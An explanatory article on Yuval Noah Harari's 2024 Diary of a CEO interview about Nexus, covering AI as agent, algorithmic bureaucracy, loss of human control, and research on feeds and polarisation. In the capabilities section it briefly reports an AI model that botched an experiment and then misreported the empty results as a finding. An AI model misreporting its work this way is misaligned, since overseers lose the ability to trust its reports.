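# Yuval Noah Harari on The Diary of a CEO: the September 2024 interview about Nexus and AI

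## The episode, its two titles and the book

On 5 September 2024 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared on The Diary of a CEO, a podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, to talk about artificial intelligence, social media and the future of democracy. The conversation lasts 1 hour 55 minutes. Harari was promoting his new book, *Nexus*, which came out five days later. The US presidential election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris was two months away. Harari argued that AI is an agent and not a tool, that algorithms are breaking the conversation democracy depends on, and that humans may lose control within ten or twenty years.

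The episode has two titles, both beginning with Harari's name. The podcast-app listing, The Diary Of CEO's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), continues with "This Election Will Tear The Country Apart!", "AI Will Control You By 2034!" and "The Dark Truth Behind Meta & X!" (Meta owns Facebook and Instagram; X is the former Twitter). The YouTube title continues with "They Are Lying About AI!" and "The Trump Kamala Election Will Tear The Country Apart!"

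Harari had already appeared on the show on 11 January 2024, in an episode of 1 hour 45 minutes that is easy to confuse with this one. The title of that episode, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), continues with "The Urgent Warning They Hope You Ignore", the quotation "More War Is Coming" and "Yuval's Chilling Future Predictions!" The January episode also covered AI, along with storytelling, the myth of the soulmate and the battle for human attention, but the book on sale then was an anniversary edition of *Sapiens*.

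### Bartlett's show

Bartlett dropped out of college to start businesses, and British viewers know him as one of the investors on the BBC programme Dragons' Den. Sataua (2026), in *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone*, describes how he began the podcast in 2017 by reading from his own diary at two in the morning, into a microphone with a sock pulled over it. About 40 people listened to the early episodes. He later began interviewing other people about their lives, and the podcast's topics spread from business to psychology, health, science and politics.

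The show already had a very large audience at the time of the Harari interview. UnHerd (2024) ranked it second in the UK and fifth in the world on Spotify that year, and the BBC put its YouTube following at seven million in December. By 1 November 2026 the channel had 21.3 million subscribers, the most of any show on YouTube's podcast charts, according to Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), a press release from the show's producer, FlightStory. FlightStory also counted just over a billion YouTube views in the first ten months of 2026, up from 399 million in the same months of 2025. The subscriber numbers are public, but the view counts are the company's own and include short clips, so they are a poor measure of how many people watch a full two-hour interview with a historian.

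By 13 November Bartlett had lost the lead to the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani, who had 22 million subscribers to Bartlett's 21.9 million, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026). Bartlett still expects the show to bring in about $60 million in 2026 from sponsors, products, subscriptions and events.

### Harari and *Nexus*

Harari is a professor of history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He started out as a historian of medieval warfare and became famous with *Sapiens*, a one-volume history of humankind, which he followed with *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. According to Bartlett's notes for the January episode, Harari's books have sold more than 45 million copies in 65 languages. He is not a computer scientist. His comparisons of AI with earlier ways of storing and spreading information are closer to his own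 field than his predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, and they deserve more trust.

*Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI* was published on 10 September 2024 and is 528 pages long. Harari uses "information network" to mean people, documents and machines linked by the information they exchange, such as a state archive, a newspaper's readership or a social media platform. He begins with oral storytelling, which he regards as the first important information technology, and continues to present-day AI.

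Much of the book is about how networks deal with their own errors. Harari calls science and democracy self-correcting, and says that totalitarian states and religions are not. Self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts or a free press, let a society find and fix its own mistakes. Reviewers have objected to parts of the book's history, but the interview depends more on the book's theory of information than on any one historical example.

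### What Harari means by information

Harari explains that theory to Bartlett between 25:25 and 28:09. He says the basic function of information is to connect people, and that it can do so whether or not it is true. A national anthem, for example, can make strangers in a stadium feel that they belong together, though hardly anyone would ask whether it is accurate. Harari disagrees with the common view that the purpose of information is to picture the world, which implies that good information is accurate and that having more of it should bring people closer to the truth.

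He adds that it often takes less time and money to connect people with fiction than with truth. Finding out what is true requires research, and the answer may be complicated or unwelcome. An inventor of stories can skip the research and make the story as simple and flattering as the audience would like. A ruler or company that only wants many people to cooperate may then have little reason to fund the research. In *Nexus*, Harari uses the European witch hunts as an example of what can happen next. So many false stories spread that they crowded out the facts in people's judgement.

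Harari compares information to food. When food was scarce, "eat more" was sensible advice for most people. Once industry could produce unlimited fat and sugar, the same advice made people ill. Harari thinks information has changed in a similar way. There is now far more of it than anyone can take in, much of it is junk, and consuming more of it does not necessarily make a person better informed.

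Harari's claim that information connects people is close to a definition, so no experiment could show it to be wrong and nothing alarming follows from it. His claim that fiction has an advantage because truth takes more work to produce could be false, and in some settings it probably is. An engineer who designs bridges from invented figures will not stay in business long, because everyone can see when a bridge falls down. Fiction should have its biggest advantage where errors take years to show, or where the people who believe them don't suffer the consequences. Much of politics seems to fit this description, as does a lot of what people read on their phones.

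This also explains why Harari cares so much about elections, courts and newspapers. If truth takes more work to produce than the alternatives, the free flow of information isn't enough to establish it, and somebody has to keep doing that work.

### The argument, and how Bartlett handles it

Over the two hours, Harari argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it makes decisions and produces new ideas by itself instead of only carrying out a human's decisions. As organisations let AI make decisions that an official or clerk would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan or a job, it also gains power. He says that democracy needs public conversation, which is being damaged by the programs that choose what people see on social media and by automated accounts that pass as people. His account of information at 25:25 is meant to explain why more information has not repaired this damage.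 He also warns that an AI system with a badly chosen goal may pursue it in ways that nobody wanted. Harari considers it an open question whether humans will stay in charge (02:54), and he proposes rules and institutions that could help.

Bartlett mostly agrees with Harari. His questions tend to invite Harari to go further, and he seldom asks for evidence. The few places where he pushes back are among the more useful parts of the conversation. He raises competition, which makes it hard for one company or country to hold back while its rivals carry on, and anonymity, which people could lose if platforms had to check who is human. He also asks who would decide what is false. These objections are to Harari's proposals for dealing with AI. Bartlett does much less to challenge the description of AI on which those proposals depend.

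Three months after the episode came out, the BBC World Service published *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, an investigation of the same habit in health episodes, where it can do more direct harm. Journalists looked at the 23 health episodes released between April and November 2024 and checked 15 of them with four medical experts. They found an average of 14 harmful claims in each, counting a claim as harmful if following it could damage someone's health. One guest promoted a ketogenic diet (very low in carbohydrates, high in fat) as a treatment for cancer and compared modern cancer treatment to "medieval cures", and Bartlett did not react. Another said that Covid vaccines had done more harm than good, and Bartlett defended airing this by saying that "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle".

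The BBC picked those 15 episodes because they contained potentially harmful claims, so their average of 14 does not describe a typical health episode. If the other eight had contained none, the average across all 23 would be about nine, which is still a lot.

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that the show was an "open-minded, long-form conversation" with people with distinguished careers or experience. It said that guests were offered "freedom of expression" and had been "thoroughly researched", and that the BBC had reviewed only a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests. The last point is fair about the show as a whole, but it does not answer the BBC's finding about the episodes it checked. Bartlett broke no broadcasting rules, because the British regulator Ofcom does not cover podcasts.

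The BBC investigation shows that a claim could go unchallenged on the show in 2024 even if no one had established that it was right. It does not show that anything Harari said was wrong. His episode fell within the eight months the investigation covered, but it was about AI and politics.

The show has since changed how it checks facts. In November 2025 Steven Bartlett (2025) announced that a medical PhD graduate had been adding on-screen notes to health episodes for over six months, so the notes began well after Harari's visit. According to Bartlett's *How The Diary Of A CEO Fact-Checks Its Episodes On Screen*, checking now covers every episode and includes a review with AI systems such as Claude and Gemini. The team decides which notes viewers see and cuts claims it judges inaccurate from the audio version. This is the show's own account, though it quotes reports in Business Insider and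 Fortune that agree with it.

### "AI Will Control You By 2034!"

The date in the podcast title, 2034, comes from a question near the start of the interview. At 02:54 Bartlett asks whether humans will still be running the world in ten years. Harari says, "I'm not sure," and adds that it depends on decisions people have yet to make. His answer seems to offer no support for the date beyond that ten-year span, counted from 2024.

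The title has some basis in what Harari believes. He thinks humans may lose control in ten or twenty years, and he clearly wants listeners to worry about it. But whoever wrote the title changed "may" to "will" and left out his condition that the outcome depends on decisions. His argument depends on that condition, because there would be no point in talking for two hours about what governments and companies should do if AI were going to control everybody by 2034 regardless. Someone who read only the title would attribute to him a prediction that he declined to make when Bartlett asked him for one.

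The YouTube title replaces the date with an accusation that unnamed people are lying. The January title also refers to an unnamed "they", and the vaccine episode that the BBC criticised went out with the words "We've Been Lied To About Medication!" This looks like a house style, and it is an odd fit for Harari, who according to the show notes spent part of the conversation on how institutions create trust.

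In the Business Insider article *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains*, Bartlett says his team arrives at such wording through A/B tests, showing different viewers different versions of a title or thumbnail and comparing how many click. He says the tests have changed the share of people who click on the show. FlightStory employs a "Head of Failure and Experimentation", Grace Miller. Barry (2026) introduces her in *How I Helped Grow Diary of a CEO to 14M Subscribers* as having helped the channel grow from 100,000 subscribers to 14 million in four years.

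Bartlett's team tests advertisements in a similar way. While recording, Bartlett presses a trackpad under his thumb when a guest says something striking. His team then uses AI to run the sentence as a Facebook ad, and the sentences that do best become the ads' titles and thumbnails. B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”* reports his claim that this raised the share of people who click from one or two per cent to 20 per cent.

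Matt Lakajev, who runs a business called Seven Figure Creators, thinks such testing pushes a show towards fear. He told Lee (2026), in *From credibility to clickbait*, that a team that split-tests forever will end up with "World War III or porn". His example is a later episode promoted with the claim that its guest had announced a world war, which in Lakajev's view the guest had not done. He offers no data for his opinion. The Harari episode is a better example because anybody can compare its title with the answer at 02:54.

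Harari remarks to Bartlett that, on a book tour, the listeners he has to impress are the algorithms. He means the programs that choose what each user of a platform sees in order to increase time spent and reactions. An author they do not recommend will reach far fewer people, however good the interview was. The titles suggest that Bartlett's team was also trying to satisfy these algorithms. The team could have chosen a misleading title without intending to mislead anyone, simply by keeping whichever version drew more clicks, since clicks do not measure accuracy. That "AI Will Control You By 2034!" won such a test is a guess, but it is what Harari's theory of information would lead one to expect, because "I'm not sure" would be a more accurate title but would probably attract far fewer clicks.

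## Why Harari calls AI an agent, and how decisions would pass to it

Harari thinks AI should be treated differently from earlier inventions because it is the first technology that is an agent rather than a tool. A printing press is a tool because it can copy a Bible or a pamphlet about witches, but a person has to write the text and choose what to print. The atom bomb was far more dangerous than the press, but it was still a tool in this sense, since people chose its targets and had to design the next bomb.

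Harari uses a coffee machine to explain to Bartlett the difference between automation and AI. A machine that makes an espresso when someone presses a button is automatic, but its makers decided in advance everything it does. If the machine instead learned a customer's habits, predicted what she wanted one morning and started making it before she pressed a button, Harari would call it AI. If it then invented a new drink and offered it to her, it would be producing new ideas as well as making decisions.

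Nobody thinks a coffee machine has desires, so the example shows that a machine can be an agent in Harari's sense without being conscious or wanting anything. It only has to do things that nobody specified beforehand. Plenty of ordinary software meets this definition. A spam filter, for example, decides which emails its owner sees, using rules that no one wrote down. The claim that AI is an agent is therefore easy to defend, but being an agent in this sense doesn't give a machine power. Someone still bought the coffee machine and left on the setting that lets it brew without asking. Harari needs a further argument about what people will allow such machines to decide.

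### "Alien" instead of "artificial"

Harari would like the A in AI to stand for "alien". "Artificial" suggests something that people made and therefore understand and control, and he thinks that is becoming less true. By "alien" he means that AI makes decisions differently from a human mind, not that it comes from outer space. People in the AI industry have since used the word too. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the company's systems an "alien mind" while urging caution, though an AI company can benefit from making its product sound formidable.

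The linguist Emily Bender dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, recommend films and generate text, and the shared label suggests that a single technology can do all of this. Changing "artificial" to "alien" doesn't solve that problem. Harari's examples include a coffee machine, a Go program and software that scores loan applicants, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

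### What AlphaGo did, and what people learned from it

Harari's main example of alien intelligence is AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, far too many for a computer to check one by one. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and Harari argues that AlphaGo found ways of playing that they had all missed.

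The AlphaGo that beat Lee first studied 30 million positions from games between human experts, then improved by playing against itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules. The story is often told as if the two were one program. AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network that took the board position as input, gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. It recorded the winner at the end of each game, and DeepMind used these games to train the network further.

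*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) gives three days and 4.9 million practice games, but that is probably the length of the whole training run.

Correcting the story helps Harari, because AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than AlphaGo that a machine can produce ideas it did not get from people. But it also makes the machine look less alien. *Learning to Play* describes how AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that human players learn, along with strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. It presumably rediscovered those openings because they are good.

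Human players then learned from the machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with the move that KataGo, a later Go program, would have chosen. The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed earlier from previously played sequences. These new moves used to be worse than familiar ones by 0.61 points on the researchers' index, and after 2016 the gap shrank to 0.09.

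Professionals seem to have gained some understanding of the game, beyond memorising the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues looked only at the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found a change that matches AlphaGo's arrival less neatly. It measured strategic tension, which is how strongly the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension began to rise around 2008, when much weaker Go programs were appearing. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since, closer to the level of the engines. AlphaGo can't have caused a change that started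 eight years before it. Both studies compare periods without a control group, so they can't rule out other causes, but a sharp improvement after six flat decades is hard to explain without Go programs.

All this counts against the idea that people will be unable to follow an alien intelligence, since Go professionals learned from one without anyone explaining its reasoning in words. But they had favourable conditions, because the rules were fixed, every game had a clear winner, and they could replay a puzzling move as often as they liked. Someone whose bank has turned down her mortgage application can't rerun it repeatedly to see what would have worked.

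### Millions of AI bureaucrats

Harari expects organisations to hand over power in small pieces to what he calls AI bureaucrats, and does not expect a single machine to seize it. A bank lets a program decide who gets a loan because it is faster and cheaper than a loan officer. An employer lets one sort job applications, and a ministry lets one divide up a budget. Social media companies already let their engagement algorithms choose what people see, which is part of a newspaper editor's job. Each of these choices may be sensible for the organisation making it.

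This becomes a problem when people can't follow the reasons for a decision. A loan officer can be wrong or prejudiced, but a customer can ask her why and a manager can overrule her. If a program weighs thousands of details in a way that nobody at the bank understands, the customer gets an answer without a reason, and the manager has little basis for overruling it. Over time the staff who used to make these decisions leave, and the bank can no longer do without the program. In government, voters can still replace a minister who relies on such a program for the budget, but the new minister depends on it too and can't explain it any better than the last one could.

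Harari uses ancient Mesopotamia to show how much power records can carry. In a small village, a field belonged to a family because the neighbours agreed that it did. Once officials kept records on clay tablets, ownership depended on having a tablet with the owner's name on it. Owners could then sell land to strangers, and a distant king could tax it. The change also gave power to whoever could read and store the tablets, and a family could lose its field because a tablet was missing, even if all the neighbours agreed that the field was theirs. Harari worries that if AI systems keep and interpret such records, their conclusions will determine who owns what.

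He took this further at Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum session *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. According to Digital Watch's summary of the same name, he argued that AI will take over everything made of words, including laws and religions. He also said countries must soon decide whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons that can hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses.

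"Millions" of AI bureaucrats now looks like a modest number. The research group Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Most would presumably be writing code or answering emails, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would have authority over anyone.

### A ten-euro phone contract

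A case from Austria shows the first steps of Harari's story in practice. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the agency had reached this result. The agency resisted, arguing partly that its method was a trade secret, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

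The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The agency had to describe in plain terms the procedure and principles it had actually used to turn personal data into a credit profile. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

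Harari is right that such decisions already happen without a human clerk, and that the person affected may have no idea why. But the reasons here were hidden at least partly because a company wanted to keep its method private. That has little to do with alien intelligence, and a court can overrule it. Humans also held the power in this case, since Dun & Bradstreet designed the score and the phone company chose to rely on it.

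The remedy gets weaker as the systems get harder to understand. A company can find out that a higher income would have changed the answer by running its program again with a different number, even if it has no idea how the program works. That would help the customer next time, but it wouldn't show her whether the program was treating people like her fairly. Everyone in the EU benefits from this customer's case, but few people will take a dispute over a €10 phone contract all the way to the EU's court in Luxembourg.

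### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject Harari's distinction. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products, which happens only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising it.

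Their essay is a good answer to stories in which a superintelligent machine suddenly takes charge, but Harari's AI bureaucrats arrive through the gradual adoption that the essay describes. He and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether people will keep meaningful control along the way. Supervision is a real safeguard if the supervisor has the time and knowledge to say no, but an employee who has to approve a thousand automated decisions a day will approve nearly all of them. A slow transition at least gives courts and regulators time to catch up, as the EU Court did in the Austrian case.

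Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raised another objection in *Science* in 2025. They think it is a mistake to see large AI models as intelligent agents at all. They see the models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A language model condenses a vast amount of human text and recombines parts of it. If they are right, the printing press is a better comparison than Harari allows.

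AlphaGo Zero doesn't fit this account, because it had no human games to condense, but it isn't a language model. Today's language models start from human text, and companies then train them by trial and error on coding and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. This second stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training in some ways, and it makes the comparison with a library less convincing than it was for earlier models. Still, Farrell and his co-authors may be closer to Harari than they seem, because their list includes bureaucracies, which can take away someone's house without being minds.

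Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Opinion: is 'superintelligence' approaching?") that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the company to its product. The same objection applies to Harari's use of "agent", and it is the most important one in practice. The Austrian customer made progress because the law required Dun & Bradstreet to give an explanation. If the company could have said that the algorithm had decided by itself, nobody would have owed the customer anything. Harari can accept this objection and keep his argument, as long as he continues to say who put the agent in charge.

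### What AI could do by late 2026

Part of this disagreement is about how capable the systems are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. Its original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update and adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

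The pace at which task lengths are growing is more certain than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model credited with ten-hour tasks might manage tasks of between about four and 23 hours.

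Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

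Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures on AI use at work inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's trend. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements it would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a discovery about the models.

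Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on how hard it is to replace a skilled employee. They are weaker evidence against Harari, because the AI bureaucrats he describes don't have to be good at their jobs. Epoch has a reputation for accuracy to protect, so it hands over a task only once a model does it well enough, as it has partly done with making basic charts. A company turning down applicants for a €10 phone contract loses very little when it gets one wrong, so it may well accept a mediocre program if the program is cheap. Epoch has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier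 transformative technology. Harari's argument depends more on how many decisions about people's lives organisations now leave to software, and how often a human reverses one, which METR and Epoch AI don't measure.

### Ten years, and ten years again

Harari has been more consistent about the direction of change than about its timing. In September 2024 he thought humans might lose control within ten or twenty years. At Davos in January 2026 he gave no new date, but compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

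In August 2026 he spoke for 67 minutes with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He again gave a period of ten years and said AI might cross critical thresholds by 2028. The financial news site cnyes covered the interview in *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* ("We are handing the keys to AI of our own accord"). According to the article, Harari still did not regard an AI takeover as inevitable. In October, he answered, "Nobody has any idea."

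A ten-year forecast points to 2034 if made in 2024, but to 2036 if repeated in 2026. A forecast whose end date keeps moving can never be proved wrong, so it is better to read "ten years" as Harari's way of saying "within your lifetime, and soon enough to worry about". His remark about 2028 is more useful because people will be able to check it, if he says which thresholds he means.

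## How algorithms, bots and fake intimacy could break democratic debate

Between 11:15 and 14:05, Harari tells Bartlett that democracy is a conversation in which people have to talk until enough of them agree on what to do, whereas in a dictatorship one person decides and everyone else obeys. The citizens of ancient Athens could walk to one place and listen to each other, but people spread across a large country had no way to hear the same news or answer one another in time. Harari thinks this is why large democracies appeared only after newspapers, and later the telegraph and radio, let millions of people follow the same debate. He thinks social media and AI are a big enough change in information technology to shake the democracies that depend on it.

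Some reviewers accept most of this. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* agrees that large-scale democracy is modern because people can't debate without knowing what is going on, and adds that few people in earlier times had any education. Australian Book Review points out that democracy, as *Nexus* describes it, needs more than conversation. Institutions must also limit leaders' power, and citizens must have a vote and enough information to correct mistakes.

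### The historians' objections

Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* objects that Harari blames the fall of the Roman Republic on weak information networks and leaves out failed land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer thinks strong networks were part of the problem. Julius Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul and needed Romans to remember him, so he wrote his *Commentaries* quickly and had them rushed home, where people probably recited them to large crowds. His fame then helped him become dictator.

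This is a good objection to Harari's account of Rome but a weaker one to his claim about democracy. Caesar's readers couldn't answer him, so the *Commentaries* were closer to a broadcast than to a conversation. Harari also accepts that the same technology can serve a dictator, since he says radio made totalitarian states possible as well as large democracies. *Reason* concedes that he may be right that Rome lacked the means for a mass democracy across its whole empire.

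Caesar's example weakens the inference that because democracy needs information technology, new information technology will shake it. In the 1930s Germany, Britain and the United States all had radio, but only Germany lost its democracy. Since the technology was much the same, the difference must have come mostly from other causes, such as the economy, the constitution or the behaviour of politicians. Harari's premise therefore supports a warning that AI could damage democracy, but not a forecast that it will.

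The historian Niall Ferguson (2025) is less polite in *The Doom Nexus*, calling Harari a "prophet of doom for the Internet Age" and accusing him of "shallow scholarship". He suspects that readers bought *Sapiens* more for its doom than its history, and regards *Homo Deus* as essentially the same book with more prophecy. Harari does often predict disaster, which is a reason to be careful with the dates he gives. But his pessimism is little evidence of whether social media is making people hate each other, which researchers have since tested directly.

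### What engagement algorithms do to politics

Harari describes the damage as a side effect of a business goal. A social media company designs its algorithm to increase engagement. The algorithm tests different posts on huge numbers of people, and posts that provoke fear, hatred and greed hold their attention. It then shows them more of these posts, even if nobody at the company wants that. After enough of these posts, people come to see the other party's voters as enemies who intend to harm them. They then have little reason to listen to those voters, or to accept losing an election to them.

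Some evidence for this predates the interview. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentions of the other side predicted sharing better than emotional language did. But users could be causing this themselves, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any algorithm.

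In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

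The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, and researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, people felt slightly worse about the other side.

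Participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those from the chronological list, although Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm keeps people on the site longer. This is close to what Harari describes. But Milli and colleagues also made a third list of tweets that each participant had asked to see more of. It contained less anger. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Some of the hostility on Twitter apparently exists because people want it, but Harari puts nearly all the blame on the algorithm.

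What people click on still differs from what they say they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and described engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

### Do hostile feeds make people more hostile?

Even if an algorithm shows people more anger, it may not change how they feel about anyone a week later. Researchers usually need a platform's help to test this, and they rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran a test without that help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install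 a browser extension that could reorder their feeds before they saw them.

A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of them. About 11 per cent of posts in an ordinary feed were hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts lower in some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, shortly before Harari's interview.

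Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The effect was much the same for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees. The experiment also can't show whether the change lasted. Still, it is the best direct evidence for Harari's claim that hostile posts turn opponents into enemies.

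It also contains evidence against his argument. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, and removing most of them had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how much they shared. Political posts of all kinds did get more engagement than other posts. The algorithm may therefore be spreading hostility because it promotes political posts, many of which are hostile. If so, a company could reduce the hostility without losing much business, which is more hopeful than what Harari says about engagement.

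During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Like the Meta researchers, they found that switching the algorithm off had no effect on political opinions. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users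 were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative political activists, and they kept following those accounts after they went back to a chronological feed. Turning off an algorithm after years of use may therefore not show what effect it had. The people whose opinions changed were among the 24 per cent of participants who had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may differ from everybody else.

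Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties in either direction. That is hard to reconcile with Harari's account, because hostility is the harm he warns about. Their result and Piccardi's could both be right if a chronological feed is itself quite hostile. Piccardi's extension removed 91 per cent of hostile posts from view, while someone who turns off the algorithm still sees angry posts from the people they follow. None of these experiments can measure what happens when politicians and journalists spend years writing for the algorithm, because their posts reach the control group too. On this evidence, algorithms can change political opinions and hostile posts can make people dislike each other a little more, but nobody has shown that algorithms are the main reason Americans find it so hard to talk to each other.

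### Bots, and the mass production of intimacy

Harari's second worry is about who takes part in the conversation. If thousands of bots (automated accounts that often pass as people) share a story, people think it is popular. The engagement algorithm also counts those shares as a sign of popularity and shows the story to more real people, which can make it popular. Older bots could do this by repeating a message, but a modern language model can also argue with people who reply.

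A person who spends an hour arguing with a bot can't win its vote, because bots can't vote. But she reveals what she cares about, which could help the bot persuade her.

Harari thinks AI could go further and "mass produce intimacy". For about a decade, companies and politicians competed for people's attention, but getting attention is a fairly weak way to change minds. A close friend can often convince people of something they would ignore in a newspaper article. A government could not employ enough people to befriend millions of its citizens, but it could give each of them a chatbot.

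The chatbot wouldn't need to feel anything. Harari defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and reach goals, and consciousness as the ability to feel things like pain, love and fear. A chess program can win without being pleased about it, so intelligence doesn't require feelings, but it is easy to assume that it does because humans use the two together. Harari doesn't claim to know whether AI could ever become conscious. He worries that it will become very good at describing feelings, and that people will believe it because they want the relationship to be real.

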